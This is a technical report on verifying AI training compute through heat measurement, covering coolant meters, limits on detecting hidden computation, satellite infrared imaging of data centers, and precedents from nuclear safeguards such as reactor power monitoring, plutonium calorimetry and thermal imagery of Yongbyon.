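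A heat meter with a 1.4% error is precise enough to expose this, but the verifier also has to know how much power the declared work should use. Suppose the verifier investigates any discrepancy of more than twice the combined error. If the estimate for the declared work is uncertain by 3%, the threshold is 6.6%, and the extra heat from the hidden training still exceeds it. If the estimate is uncertain by 5%, the threshold rises to 10.4%, and all 800 chips could train for the month without triggering an investigation. A better test of how much power the declared work uses would lower the threshold.

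Hidden work is harder to find on servers that the operator has declared as busy. In their A100 experiments, Kimpson and colleagues calculate β, the largest amount of hidden computing that an energy reading can't rule out. They express it as a fraction of what the chip could do at its peak rate in the declared number format. If energy were the only limit, it would be:

β = [*h*(*r*₁ − *r*₂) + *w*] / *r*₃

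Here *h* is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the most and least energy that a declared operation might take. The term *w* is the uncertainty in the chip's overhead, spread over its full capacity, and *r*₃ is the least energy that a hidden operation needs. For declared 16-bit work, they found that *r*₁ was 2.19 picojoules, *r*₂ was 1.10, *w* was 0.13 and *r*₃ was 0.51.

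More declared work makes the total energy less certain, which makes hidden work easier to conceal, but it also leaves less time on the chip for anything else. The worst case is at *h* = 0.42, where these two limits meet and β is 1.16. β can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. An ordinary training run at 40% utilization would be close to this.

The formula allows every uncertainty to favor the operator at once, which may not be possible in practice. In a real test, Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true worst case for this chip is probably between 0.41 and 1.16.

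If the verifier knows the chip's clock speed and can repeat the declared work and measure its energy closely, β falls to 0.34. Without the clock speed, β stays at about 1. Reducing it to 0.059 requires further assumptions about the chip's overhead and what the hidden work was. Heat measurements give the same total as an ideal power meter, but with larger errors, so they can't improve on these figures. They are therefore more useful for checking that idle chips are idle than for checking that busy chips are doing only what the operator declared.

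### What a slow signal gives away

Smoothing limits what a heat meter can reveal, which also makes the meter less threatening to the operator. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers worked out a model's structure and settings from a chip's magnetic emissions or memory traffic. In the worst case that Cankaya considers, the verifier is a hostile state trying to steal model weights, code and training data. An operator facing such a verifier would have good reason to refuse a probe that takes 200,000 readings a second.

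At 16 bits per reading, the current probe on Kimpson's single chip would produce about a terabyte in 30 days. A heat meter for the whole site that reported an hourly average to the nearest 1% would need about 7 bits per report, or roughly 630 bytes over the same period. Those 630 bytes could hold very little information about a model's design, and the coolant would already have removed most of the signals that might carry it.

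Even a small amount of data can be sensitive, though. Hourly heat readings could show when a large run started, how long it lasted, when equipment failed and how quickly the site was growing, which a competitor might value.

Even after smoothing, a verifier with a fast thermometer could recover some of a perfectly steady rhythm from the noise by combining thousands of cycles. Real training rhythms drift, which makes this harder, and reporting only hourly averages would prevent it.

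The operator could reduce the disclosure further by keeping the readings on site. Cankaya proposes that sensors that detect suspicious radio and sound emissions should send the verifier only an alarm. Similarly, a device beside a heat meter could compare the heat with the declared work and report only large discrepancies. Both sides would have to trust that device, but its task would be simple enough to inspect.

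Cankaya's own system handles the prompts and answers themselves, so it needs much more protection than a heat meter. It has one-way links, equipment to remove hidden signals and at least three sets of computers from different suppliers that check one another. The extra protection may be worth the trouble, because the system can reveal things that heat measurements can't. But states that don't yet trust each other enough for anything more intrusive would find a heat meter easier to accept as a first step.

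This advantage is smaller if the verifier also installs an electricity meter to cross-check the heat, because a fast electricity meter would record the signals that the coolant removes. The cross-check needs only hourly totals, so the operator could insist that the meter report nothing else, but would then have to trust it to discard the rest. A heat meter on the main pipe requires less trust because very little of the fast signal reaches it.

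## How an infrared sensor sees a data center

Unlike a heat meter, an infrared sensor measures only the radiation from surfaces in its view. An analyst has to estimate surface temperature from that radiation, then use the temperature to estimate how much heat the site gives off. Temperature estimates are usually accurate to within a few degrees for ordinary building materials. Heat output in megawatts is much harder to estimate, because most of a data center's heat leaves in moving air and water vapor, which hardly show up in an infrared image.

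### From radiation to temperature

Every surface emits infrared radiation, and a hotter surface emits more. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the total:

*M* = εσ*T*⁴

*M* is the power emitted per square meter, *T* is the surface's absolute temperature in kelvins, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity ε is the ratio of the power the surface emits to the power a perfect emitter would emit at the same temperature. A surface with an emissivity of 0.95 emits 397 watts per square meter at 293 K (20°C) and 454 at 303 K.

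A sensor detects only a narrow range of wavelengths, so analysts also need Planck's law, which describes how much an object emits at each wavelength. A hotter object emits more at every wavelength, and its emission peaks at a shorter wavelength. The Sun, at nearly 5,800 K, peaks at about 0.5 micrometers (μm, millionths of a meter), which is visible light. A roof at 293 K peaks at about 10 μm.

The radiation that reaches a satellite in a given band is:

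*L* = τ[ε*B*(*T*) + (1 − ε)*L*ₛ] + *L*ₐ

*B*(*T*) is what a perfect emitter at the surface's temperature would emit, according to Planck's law. Surfaces with an emissivity below 1 also reflect some radiation from the sky, *L*ₛ. The atmosphere lets through a fraction τ of the total and adds its own emission, *L*ₐ. To find *T*, the analyst subtracts *L*ₐ, divides by τ, corrects for reflection and emissivity, and solves Planck's law for *T*. An analyst who skips these corrections gets the brightness temperature, which is the temperature of a perfect emitter that would give the same reading.

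The sensor's electrical output must first be converted into a measurement of radiation, which requires a reference. According to NASA, the thermal sensor on Landsat 9, a US government satellite, has an internal near-perfect emitter for this purpose and can also take readings of empty space. A design fault can still make the temperatures less accurate, as happened with Landsat 8, whose sensor let in stray light from outside the image.

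Emissivity causes few problems for most building materials. Aleman and Garrett (2015), in *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)*, report measured emissivities of 0.98 for a cooling tower deck of plastic and metal and 0.95 for a wooden one, and they used 0.96 for both. Bare metal, however, can appear much colder than it is. A metal roof at 30°C with an emissivity of 0.2, under a clear sky with a brightness temperature of −43°C, would have a brightness temperature of about −23°C at a wavelength of 10.9 μm, because bare metal emits little radiation and about half of the radiation coming from the roof would be reflected from the sky.

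The atmosphere also reduces contrast. If it transmits 80% of the radiation, two surfaces that differ by 10 K appear to differ by about 8 K. Water vapor absorbs some infrared wavelengths more than others, so comparing two bands helps an analyst estimate how much the atmosphere has changed the reading. NASA says Landsat's current sensors have two thermal bands for this reason. Correcting readings from a satellite with only one band requires weather data.

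### Mid-wave and long-wave infrared

Air is fairly transparent in two infrared ranges, mid-wave (about 3 to 5 μm) and long-wave (about 8 to 14 μm). Surfaces at everyday temperatures emit far more in the long-wave range. By Planck's law, a perfect emitter at 293 K emits about seven times as much radiation per micrometer of wavelength at 10.9 μm as at 4.5 μm.

Mid-wave emission changes faster with temperature, though. Around 293 K, one extra kelvin raises emission by 3.7% at 4.5 μm but only 1.6% at 10.9 μm. A 1% error in measured radiation therefore causes a temperature error of 0.27 K in the mid-wave band and 0.64 K in the long-wave band. Errors in emissivity also cause smaller temperature errors in the mid-wave band. If an analyst assumes an emissivity of 0.95 for a surface whose true value is 0.90, under the same cold sky as before, the temperature estimate is about 1.3 K too low at 4.5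 μm and 2.4 K too low at 10.9 μm.

These advantages apply at night, because by day a mid-wave sensor also picks up reflected sunlight. Suppose a surface reflects 5% of the light from an overhead Sun. Ignoring absorption by the air, the reflection adds about 8% to the surface's own emission at 4.5 μm, which makes the surface look about 2 K too warm. The reflection adds about two-thirds at 3.7 μm but less than 0.1% at 10.9 μm, so it is negligible for a long-wave sensor.

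Mid-wave sensors can also produce sharper images, because shorter waves spread out less as they pass through a telescope. A telescope of a given size can resolve detail about 2.4 times finer at 4.5 μm than at 10.9 μm, which is useful on a small satellite. Long-wave sensors are safer for measuring absolute temperatures by day, and mid-wave sensors are better for fine detail at night.

### How much of the heat an image can register

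Suppose a 10-megawatt data center has 2,000 square meters of warm surface, such as the tops of its cooling units, at 303 K, while its surroundings are at 293 K. With an emissivity of 0.95, the extra radiation is:

0.95 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × (303⁴ − 293⁴) × 2,000 ≈ 114,000 watts

That is 114 kilowatts, or about 1% of the site's heat. The same surface would have to be at about 290°C to radiate all 10 megawatts.

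The other 99% of the heat leaves mainly in air that fans blow through the cooling equipment. Carrying away 10 megawatts takes about 1,000 kilograms of air per second if the air warms by 10 K. Designers choose bands in which air is transparent so that the sensor can image the ground. The warm exhaust is also transparent in these bands, so the sensor records the fan blades, grilles and coils below it. These surfaces are roughly as warm as the air passing over them, so their temperature helps in estimating the exhaust temperature, but not how much air is moving.

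If the operator halves both the load and the airflow, the air still warms by 10 K and the image hardly changes. If the operator halves the load but leaves the fans at full speed, the air warms by only 5 K. How much a drop in computing changes the image therefore depends on the fan controls. At a site with many identical cooling units, the number of warm units might be a better guide to the load than their temperature, provided the operator switches off units that aren't needed.

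The roof above the servers may show little of their heat. If it conducts 0.3 watts per square meter for each °C of difference between inside and outside, and the inside is 20°C warmer, 6 watts reach each square meter of its outer surface. On a calm night, a surface might lose about 10 watts per square meter for each °C it is warmer than its surroundings, so the roof would be only 0.6°C warmer than an unheated one. A poorly insulated warehouse with ordinary heating could easily look warmer than a building full of AI accelerators.

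### What pixel size does to a warm surface

A sensor gives one reading per pixel, which is an average over the patch of ground that the pixel covers. The 2,000 square meters of warm surface would fill a fifth of a pixel 100 meters across, so a 10 K difference would raise the pixel's average by about 2 K. If the surface were split evenly among four pixels, each would rise by only about 0.5 K.

A pixel's average temperature doesn't show what warmed it. A rise of 2 K could come from 2,000 square meters at 10 K above the surroundings, 500 square meters at 40 K, or a whole pixel of dark asphalt 2 K warmer than the grass next to it. The sensor on Landsat 9 has random noise of about 0.08 K, so it could easily detect a 2 K rise. But the rise would be hard to attribute, because ordinary ground varies by as much as that from one pixel to the next.

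In an image with 3.5-meter pixels, the same surface would cover about 160 pixels, and most would show the full 10 K. An analyst could see the shape of the cooling units and compare them with the roof beside them. A single unit measuring 2.3 by 12 meters, 10 K warmer than its surroundings, would raise the average of a 100-meter pixel by less than 0.03 K, which is below Landsat 9's noise. The same unit would cover about two 3.5-meter pixels.

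Data suppliers can publish temperatures on a finer grid than the sensor measured. Piksel's *Landsat 9 Surface Temperature*, an Indonesian government data page, offers the satellite's temperatures on a 30-meter grid, although the sensor's pixels are 100 meters across. The finer grid makes the data easier to combine with Landsat's other images, but it doesn't add detail, so neighboring squares aren't separate measurements.

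### Three kinds of thermal satellite sensor

The Landsat satellites, the ECOSTRESS instrument on the International Space Station and the commercial satellite HotSat-2 involve very different compromises. NASA designed ECOSTRESS to measure water stress in plants. The British company SatVu built HotSat-2 to monitor industry and infrastructure, and the satellite had entered commercial service by June 2026, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026).

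| | Landsat 8 and 9 | ECOSTRESS | HotSat-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal bands | Two long-wave: 10.6–11.2 and 11.5–12.5 μm | Five long-wave, within 8–12.5 μm | One mid-wave: 4.325–4.95 μm by day, 3.7–4.95 μm at night |
| Pixel | 100 m | 69 × 38 m | 3.5 m |
| Time between visits | 16 days each, 8 days together | Irregular; full coverage takes 4 days | 1 day |
| Sensitivity | About 0.08 K (Landsat 9) | 0.1 K or better | Under 2 K for its predecessor, HotSat-1 |
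| Size of image | Strip 185 km wide | Strip about 384 km wide | 4.5 × 3.5 km |

The interval for Landsat comes from *Radiometric Performance of the Landsat Thermal Infrared Sensor Instruments*, by Barsi, Montanaro and colleagues. The ECOSTRESS figures come from NASA's *ECOsystem Spaceborne Thermal Radiometer Experiment on Space Station (ECOSTRESS)* (2019) and *ECOSTRESS Spectral Bands*, and from *Instrument*, an entry in the World Meteorological Organization's catalog. The HotSat-2 figures come from UP42's sales page, *SatVu*, which doesn't list a sensitivity, so the table uses HotSat-1's, from ESA's *About HotSat-1*. HotSat-1 worked for only about six months before it failed in December 2023.

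HotSat-2's great advantage is its resolution. "We can see a vehicle, they can see a building," SatVu's chief executive told The National, comparing its cameras with Landsat's and those of Europe's Copernicus program. The comparison is fair but may slightly overstate Landsat's resolution, since one of its thermal pixels covers a hectare, about 800 times the area of a HotSat-2 pixel. HotSat-2's pixels are 3.5 meters wide only when the satellite looks straight down, however. HotSat-1's pixels grew to 6.8 meters at its steepest viewing angle of 45°, and ESA assumed angles that steep when it gave that satellite a daily revisit time.

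A sensitivity of 2 K would probably be enough to pick out a cooling unit 10 K warmer than the roof, though it is poorer than Landsat's. Averaging over pixels reduces the error further. If the errors in 160 pixels were independent, the error in their average would be less than 0.2 K. SatVu's *Thermal Imagery* describes how the company also combines several frames from one pass to reduce noise. Neither method would remove an error that affected every pixel equally, such as one from a poor correction for the atmosphere.

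The small images make searching a large area slow. HotSat-1 could take 200 a day, covering about 3,200 square kilometers. At that rate, one satellite would need nearly six months of clear skies to cover France once. Landsat routinely covers areas that large, but its pixels can blur a medium-sized site into its surroundings. SatVu intends to launch more satellites, and Payload reports plans for ten, which together could image a place up to 20 times a day.

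ECOSTRESS is on the space station, which passes over a place at different times of day, while Landsat and HotSat-2 keep to fixed local times. The varying times would suit the test Scher and Thiergart suggested, which looks for buildings whose temperature changes little between day and night. HotSat-2 can also take day and night images, but in different bands, and sunlight affects only the daytime band, so comparing them needs care. ECOSTRESS covers only latitudes up to 53.6° north and south, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of scientific software, so it can't observe Meta's data center in Odense. WMO lists the instrument's period of use as 2018 to 2026, so it may not be available for much longer.

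### Different cooling equipment at the same load

Rooftop chillers and dry coolers are the easiest equipment to interpret, because they release heat by warming air. Trane Technologies (2026), a manufacturer, shows an air-cooled chiller as a deck of fans over condenser coils, with a compressor below. The compressor makes the refrigerant hotter than the outdoor air, so the coils are warm even on a hot day. A dry cooler has no compressor, so its coils can't be hotter than the liquid coming from the building. On a warm day, it may show less contrast than a chiller, even if both remove the same amount of heat from the servers.

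*Cooling Towers*, a handbook chapter from the US engineering society ASHRAE, states that air-cooled equipment can economically cool water to within about 11 K of the outdoor air temperature. A cooling tower can cool it to within 2 or 3 K of the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporation alone can reach. The wet-bulb temperature is below the air temperature unless the air is saturated, so parts of a working tower can be cooler than the air around it.

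A cooling tower can cool the air that passes through it. According to ASHRAE, the same heat load can be split very differently between warming the air and evaporating water, depending on the incoming air. Suppose a tower releases 10 megawatts into 400 kilograms of air per second, and the air leaves saturated. On a hot, dry day, at 35°C and 30% relative humidity, the air leaves at about 27.5°C, which is 7.5 K cooler than it entered. On a cool, damp day, at 5°C and 80% humidity, it leaves at about 14.6°C, nearly 10 K warmer. An analyst looking for a warm spot would find one only on the second day, although the tower releases the same heat on both.

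Measurements at the Savannah River Site, a US government nuclear complex, show a similar effect. Aleman and Garrett compared the air entering and leaving one section of a cooling tower. With the fan on, the air left 1.2°C cooler than it entered, on average, while the water cooled by 3.55°C. With the fan off, the air left 7.3°C warmer than it entered, but the water cooled by only 1.3°C. If the water flow was the same in both cases, the tower removed nearly three times as much heat when its exhaust was cool as when it was warm. The weather may explain part of the difference, since the fan-off readings ran from late September to December and the fan-on readings began in July.

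Aleman and Garrett's model is designed to deal with this. It starts with a guess at the temperature of the hot water entering the tower, calculates how warm the exhaust should be in that day's weather, and adjusts the guess until the result matches the image. The drop in water temperature and the water flow determine how much heat the tower removes. The user has to know or estimate the flow, the weather and whether the fans are on, and a satellite image may not provide any of these.

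The best place to measure a tower's exhaust temperature is its throat, the opening around the fan, but satellites can seldom resolve it. The two example towers in Aleman and Garrett's manual have throats 4.1 and 6.4 meters across, so each would cover the area of only one to three pixels even in a HotSat-2 image. A raised rim surrounds the throat and typically hides it completely when the line of sight is more than about 45° from vertical. HotSat-2 can look up to 45° to the side, and because the Earth is curved, its line of sight then reaches the ground at nearly 50° from vertical. When the throat is hidden, the sensor sees only the deck and the outside of the rim, which makes the heat estimate much less certain.

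A sensor that can see into the throat will still misread its temperature. Montanaro (2009), in *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers*, simulated the radiation from fan blades and tower walls as it passed through the moist exhaust, and produced corrections for many combinations of conditions. Aleman and Garrett's manual gives an example for a camera with 13-centimeter pixels flown at 350 feet. With the coefficients listed there, the camera would read 1.8 K too low if it averaged over the fan blades and the gaps between them, and 0.8 K too low if it used only the gaps. These errors remain after atmospheric correction, and they are large compared with the 1.2°C difference measured with the fan on.

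Some sites change cooling methods with the weather. *Thermosyphon Cooler Hybrid System for Water Savings*, by Carter, Liu and colleagues, describes a US computing center that combines a cooling tower with a dry cooler. The controls use more evaporation when it is most useful and more dry cooling when conditions allow. The warm surfaces in an infrared image could therefore shift from one piece of equipment to another without any change in computing.

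### Sun, wind, cloud and season

Sunlight can easily produce a stronger signal than the cooling equipment. Suppose a roof receives 800 watts of sunlight per square meter and loses 20 watts per square meter for every degree it is warmer than the air. A dark roof that absorbs 70% of the light settles at about 28 K above the air temperature, and a pale one that absorbs 30% settles at about 12 K above it, a 16 K difference due only to color. Concrete and asphalt stay warm after sunset, so late night is usually a better time to take images, and Aleman and Garrett treat it as the typical time. Surfaces also change temperature slowly then, which makes their heat balance easier to calculate, although dew and frost can release a little heat as they form.

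Wind removes heat from exposed surfaces and brings them closer to air temperature. If it doubles the heat a warm duct or transformer loses for each degree of difference from the air temperature, that difference roughly halves while the total heat released stays the same. Wind also pushes extra air through a cooling tower whose fans are off, so the tower may look cooler in a breeze even though it is removing more heat.

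Thick cloud blocks infrared radiation from the ground, so the sensor measures the temperature of the cloud instead. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises monitoring that works "24/7, regardless of weather", which can't be true under thick cloud. UP42 lists cloud cover as a limitation of SatVu's images, and customers who order a new image may have to accept one in which cloud hides at least part of the scene.

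Winter makes dry equipment easier to see because the ground is cold while the coolant is still warm. An operator may also slow the fans to save electricity, and if this halves the airflow, the exhaust is twice as far above the outdoor temperature. A cooling tower's exhaust is also warmer than the winter air, but ASHRAE notes that its plume of vapor is especially dense in cool weather. Droplets in the plume can block the view of the tower, so the sensor may measure the plume instead.

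These effects make it risky to compare two sites, or the same site in January and July. Comparing images of one site taken at the same hour in similar weather is much safer, because the materials, the viewing angle and the cooling equipment can stay the same. SatVu claims that its satellites can detect changes in workload by observing chillers and substations, but it gives no figures for how large a change must be to be detected.

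### Calibrating an image against known power

An analyst needs two calibrations to convert images into megawatts, one from radiation to temperature and one from temperature to power. The satellite's operator can do the first by imaging places of known temperature. *An Enhanced Automated Process to Support Landsat Thermal Band Absolute Calibration* (Gerace, Dileas and Montanaro, 2015) describes using large bodies of water, where buoys record the temperature and weather balloons record the state of the atmosphere. For the Multispectral Thermal Imager, a satellite developed by US government laboratories, Garrett, Kurzeja and colleagues chose 13 sites for ground measurements, including a cold mountain lake and several cooling lakes and towers.

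SatVu's standard images aren't suitable for this without conversion, because their pixel values are relative to the coldest pixel, which is set to zero. A single unusually cold roof could therefore change the value of every other pixel. UP42 also sells a version in brightness temperature, which an analyst would need. The location error in these images may be as much as 15 meters, several times the width of a cooling fan, so the analyst would have to line up successive images by matching the edges of buildings.

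Calibrating temperature against power requires the site operator's cooperation. For each image, the operator would need to supply the heat or electricity reading at that moment, the water flow and temperatures, the number and speed of the running fans, and the weather at the site. Garrett's *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing* describes similar measurements at five US power plants. A team measured water temperatures and local weather and, at a plant with cooling towers, the temperature and humidity of the air inside a tower. The Multispectral Thermal Imager observed the plants for about two years, which yielded between 10 and 33 good, clear images to analyze.

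That is a small number for separating the effects of load, wind, humidity and fan speed. If each image gave the power to within 30%, with independent errors, averaging 36 images would reduce the error to 5%. HotSat-2 could collect them faster, with about 120 usable images a year if it visited daily and skies were clear a third of the time. More images wouldn't correct a wrong assumption about the water flow, though, because that mistake would bias every power estimate in the same direction.

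The images would also have to cover a range of loads. If a data center runs at nearly constant power, an analyst can't tell from its images how they would change at half the load. The best opportunity may come before the servers arrive, when operators test the cooling system with electric boilers or heaters. They could hold the load at 25, 50, 75 and 100% of capacity for a few nights each while a satellite or an aircraft took images. The electricity meter would measure the true heat, and nobody would have to reveal anything about AI work.

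The analyst should then test the result on images not used in the calibration, preferably from another site. A calibration for dry coolers wouldn't apply to cooling towers, and one for fixed-speed fans might fail at a site where fan speed varies. A verifier would probably need reference sites for each common design. At an undeclared site, the verifier would also have to identify the design from the image and guess how the operator runs the fans.

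## Heat measurement in nuclear verification

Nuclear verification offers the closest working precedents for measuring AI computing by its heat. The IAEA meters the coolant of some research reactors to check how much power they produce, and laboratories measure the heat plutonium gives off to work out how much of it a container holds. Independent analysts also study thermal satellite images of reactors that inspectors can't visit, but the images have mostly shown only whether a reactor was running. The coolant and plutonium measurements give quantities, but they depend on each fission or radioactive decay releasing a nearly fixed amount of energy. AI verifiers lack this advantage because the energy released per calculation on a chip varies.

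### Metering the coolant of a research reactor

A research reactor supplies neutrons for experiments and to make medical isotopes. It can also make plutonium for weapons, since uranium-238 that captures a neutron soon decays into plutonium-239. A reactor running at higher power produces more neutrons, so its power limits how much plutonium it can make.

The IAEA's 2011 handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes the advanced thermohydraulic power monitor, which records the temperature and flow of the water in a reactor's primary cooling loop, which carries heat away from the core. The monitor uses these readings to calculate the heat flow and total energy, as a data center's heat meter would. Inspectors compare the results with the operator's declaration to judge whether the reactor could have made a substantial amount of weapons material. They can then adjust how often they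 visit, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Verifying the Research*.

According to the handbook, one reason to measure heat instead of radiation is that operators of research reactors sometimes rearrange the core, which changes the radiation around it but not the heat that each fission releases. Power plants have more stable layouts, and for them *A New Instrument for the Confirmation of Declared Power Histories*, by Dowdy, Robba and colleagues, describes a monitor that counts neutrons leaking through the shielding. Inspectors first have to calibrate it on the same reactor over a period when they can confirm the power.

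A reactor's heat output sets an upper limit on how much plutonium it can make. Each fission of uranium-235 releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, so a reactor running at one megawatt has about 2.7 × 10²¹ fissions a day. Each fission releases about 2.4 neutrons on average, and one of them has to cause another fission to keep the reactor going. That leaves at most 1.4 neutrons per fission to make plutonium, enough for about 1.5 grams per megawatt-day.

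Real reactors make less plutonium than the theoretical maximum, because some neutrons escape and other materials absorb some. *Safeguards at research reactors* (Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm, 1996) cites studies showing that a research reactor below about 25 megawatts can't make eight kilograms of plutonium in a year. Eight kilograms is the IAEA's "significant quantity", the amount at which the agency can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb. Running at 25 megawatts for a year produces 9,125 megawatt-days of heat, so the studies imply a limit of about 0.88 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, more than half the theoretical maximum.

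Suppose an operator declares that a reactor runs at 40 megawatts for 300 days a year. That is 12,000 megawatt-days, enough to make about 10.5 kilograms of plutonium at the same rate. If the reactor ran at 50 megawatts instead, it could make about 13.2 kilograms, and inspectors would have to account for the difference. Reid, Budlong-Sylvester and Anzelon (2016), in *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors*, consider this kind of cheating realistic because many reactors have large enough safety margins to run above their official rating. An operator could also run the reactor for more hours than declared. A power meter would detect both, and inspectors can check in advance whether the pumps and heat exchangers could handle the extra heat.

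A reactor running exactly as declared could still make undeclared plutonium if the operator put uranium targets in or near the core, and the heat would look the same. Reid and colleagues therefore treat the power record as an upper bound on plutonium production and rely on other methods to find the targets, such as cameras on the routes out of the core and swabs from the shielded rooms where workers handle irradiated material. Heat measurements in a data center have the same limitation.

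### Accuracy and protection against tampering

The IAEA's handbook doesn't give the power monitor's accuracy, and published figures are hard to find. Reid and colleagues say only that measuring temperature and flow has had "some success" and that more investment could improve it. One operator's experience suggests errors can be much larger than the instruments' specifications imply.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a research reactor called the NBSR. *Managing Systematic Errors in the NBSR Thermal Power Determination* (2017) reports that heat measurements on the reactor's secondary cooling loop once indicated a thermal power of about 29 megawatts. The temperature sensors were of low quality and didn't reach far enough into the pipe. After new fittings put the sensors at the proper depth, the measurement was 20 megawatts, give or take 3. If the new reading is right,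 the old one was about 45% too high.

The primary loop also had inconsistent temperature readings, and thermodynamic analysis couldn't settle which sensors were at fault. The operators found the faulty ones by putting the sensors in a bath of known temperature. A data center's verifier could face the same difficulty, since a heat balance that fails to add up doesn't show which instrument is faulty.

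The remaining uncertainty of 3 megawatts is 15% of the reactor's power, about ten times the 1.4% calculated earlier for a data center's water loop. New instruments in a modern building should be more accurate than those in an old reactor, but the difference is a reason not to trust a calculated error until someone has tested it on site.

Even a 15% error can be tolerable in nuclear verification. For the 40-megawatt reactor, it corresponds to about 1.6 kilograms of plutonium a year, a fifth of a significant quantity. The error becomes dangerous if it stays in the same direction, because it would then add up to nearly eight kilograms in five years. A 1.4% error would correspond to only about 150 grams a year.

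To make cheating harder, the IAEA uses its own temperature sensors and acoustic flow meters at the reactors it monitors this way, and it seals the monitor's cabinet. The seal shows whether someone has opened the cabinet, though it can't prevent them from doing so. According to the IAEA, each seal has a unique identity, so an operator can't simply replace a broken one with a copy. Inspectors check some types on the spot and send others to headquarters. Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the agency often protects it with two devices that work differently, such as a seal and a camera, so that one trick or failure won't defeat both.

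Reid and colleagues also recommend that operators file a daily report of what the reactor did and what it will do the next day, using an IAEA-owned system that only the agency can read. Combined with unannounced inspections, these reports would make it hard for operators to rewrite their records afterward. Data center operators could declare their workloads the same way.

The IAEA also has a precedent for limiting what an instrument discloses. At some uranium enrichment plants, a monitor measures radiation and gas pressure to check that the plant isn't making highly enriched uranium, and it gives inspectors only a go/no-go result. A heat meter could follow the same principle by reporting only large discrepancies.

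Coolant monitoring remains a specialized measure. Curtis, Schanfein and colleagues (2013), in *Opportunities for Process Monitoring Techniques at Delayed Access Facilities*, describe it as typical for research reactors above 25 megawatts. Only about ten of these were under safeguards, the IAEA's system of checks, in 1996, so the agency has used it at few sites. Some smaller reactors have no cooling loop to monitor.

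Curtis and colleagues expect that cost would discourage monitoring the process inside smaller reactors, and that cameras and seals would usually remain the better choice. Reid and colleagues would extend power monitoring to some of these reactors, since states have misused small reactors too. Cost is probably a weaker objection at a large data center, which already has cooling loops and may have suitable sensors.

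### Measuring plutonium by its heat

Plutonium also gives off heat when it is just sitting in a container, because its atoms decay. A laboratory can put the container in a calorimeter, measure the heat and calculate how much plutonium is inside:

*m* = *W* / (*f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂ + …)

*m* is the mass of plutonium in grams and *W* the heat in watts. Each *f* is the amount of one isotope per gram of plutonium, and each *p* is the heat that a gram of that isotope gives off. Americium-241, which forms as one of the plutonium isotopes decays, needs its own term because it gives off a lot of heat.

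Roche, Perry and colleagues (1978), in *Calorimetric Systems Designed for In-Field Nondestructive Assay of Plutonium-Bearing Materials*, report that calorimeters can measure heat with a precision better than 0.1%. The result doesn't depend on the plutonium's chemical form or on how it is arranged in the container, and the operator can calibrate the instrument with an electric heater. Faster measurements can be less precise. The design targets in *Test and evaluation of the Argonne BPAC10 Series air chamber calorimeter* were an average measurement time below 20 minutes and a precision better than 1% for samples giving off more than one watt.

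Calculating the mass of plutonium from that heat requires knowing the isotopic composition. A gram of plutonium-239 gives off about 1.9 milliwatts, a gram of plutonium-240 about 7.1 and a gram of americium-241 about 114. *The Assay of Plutonium Metal by Gamma Spectrometry and Calorimetry*, by Bowersox and Wagner, covers metal with 4 to 15% plutonium-240 by weight and 100 to 10,000 parts per million of americium. If the other isotopes are ignored, five watts would indicate about 2.3 kilograms of plutonium at the low end of both ranges and 1.3 kilograms at the high end.

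Laboratories determine plutonium's isotopic composition from its gamma rays, since each isotope emits them at characteristic energies. *Plutonium Calorimetric Assay*, a training course at Los Alamos National Laboratory, teaches this measurement together with calorimetry. Bowersox and Wagner combined the two to measure pieces containing one to three kilograms of plutonium, and their results were within 0.2% of those from chemical analysis.

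The conversion from heat to mass is valid only while the material's composition stays the same. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, says that a laboratory has to redetermine the heat per gram if different batches are mixed or americium is lost in processing. According to DIN Media's summary, an ASTM test method requires the proportions of the plutonium isotopes and the ratio of americium to plutonium.

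A verifier of AI computing needs the energy per operation to convert heat into an amount of computation, just as a laboratory needs the isotopic composition to convert heat into a mass of plutonium. The isotopes in a sealed container change slowly and predictably, and can be identified from the gamma rays that pass through its walls, but the energy per operation can change whenever an operator starts a different job. It also varies much more. The plutonium mixtures in the example differ by a factor of 1.8 in heat per gram, whereas the earlier comparison of chips and number formats gave an 18-fold difference in computation for the same heat. Probes on the chips' power cables might eventually help to identify the work, as gamma rays help to identify isotopes, but they are far from achieving agreement within 0.2%.

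### Thermal images of reactors

The IAEA has no inspectors at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear center, so outside analysts rely heavily on satellites. The 5 MWe reactor there, named for its nominal electrical output, makes plutonium. The Experimental Light Water Reactor, which is newer and larger, stands beside it. Both discharge cooling water into the Kuryong River.

When heat was weak, early thermal images couldn't show whether a reactor was running at low power or not running at all. *Checks and Balances* (2016), published by the North Korea analysis website 38 North, concluded that the older reactor had either run intermittently at low power throughout 2015 or not run at all. Images from January to August 2016 showed no significant change, which was consistent with the reactor either not having restarted or running at limited capacity.

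In January 2017, an ordinary satellite photograph showed the effect of warm discharge from the Yongbyon reactor: a strip of open water ran downstream from the outlet in a mostly frozen river. 38 North's *North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* (2017) judged that the reactor was very likely operating, but that its power level was "impossible to estimate" without knowing the water's temperature rise or flow. The size of the open patch is also a poor measure of the reactor's power because the river dilutes the discharge to a degree that depends on the river's own flow.

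38 North's *North Korea’s Yongbyon Facility* (2017) reported elevated heat over the newer reactor that same winter, in December 2016 and January 2017, but described operation as unlikely because the pattern didn't appear in the following six months. Workers might instead have been heating the pipes to stop them from freezing.

Later images sometimes supported firmer statements. Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that images from September to November 2021 gave "clear and conclusive evidence" that the older reactor was running. Ordinary satellite photographs also showed water leaving the reactor and what was probably steam, so the conclusion didn't rest on infrared alone. In early 2022, Beyond Parallel's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon* found a semicircle of thawed water around the discharge pipe.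 It described several other warm buildings, including a plutonium processing laboratory and a centrifuge plant, only as "occupied, but not necessarily operational".

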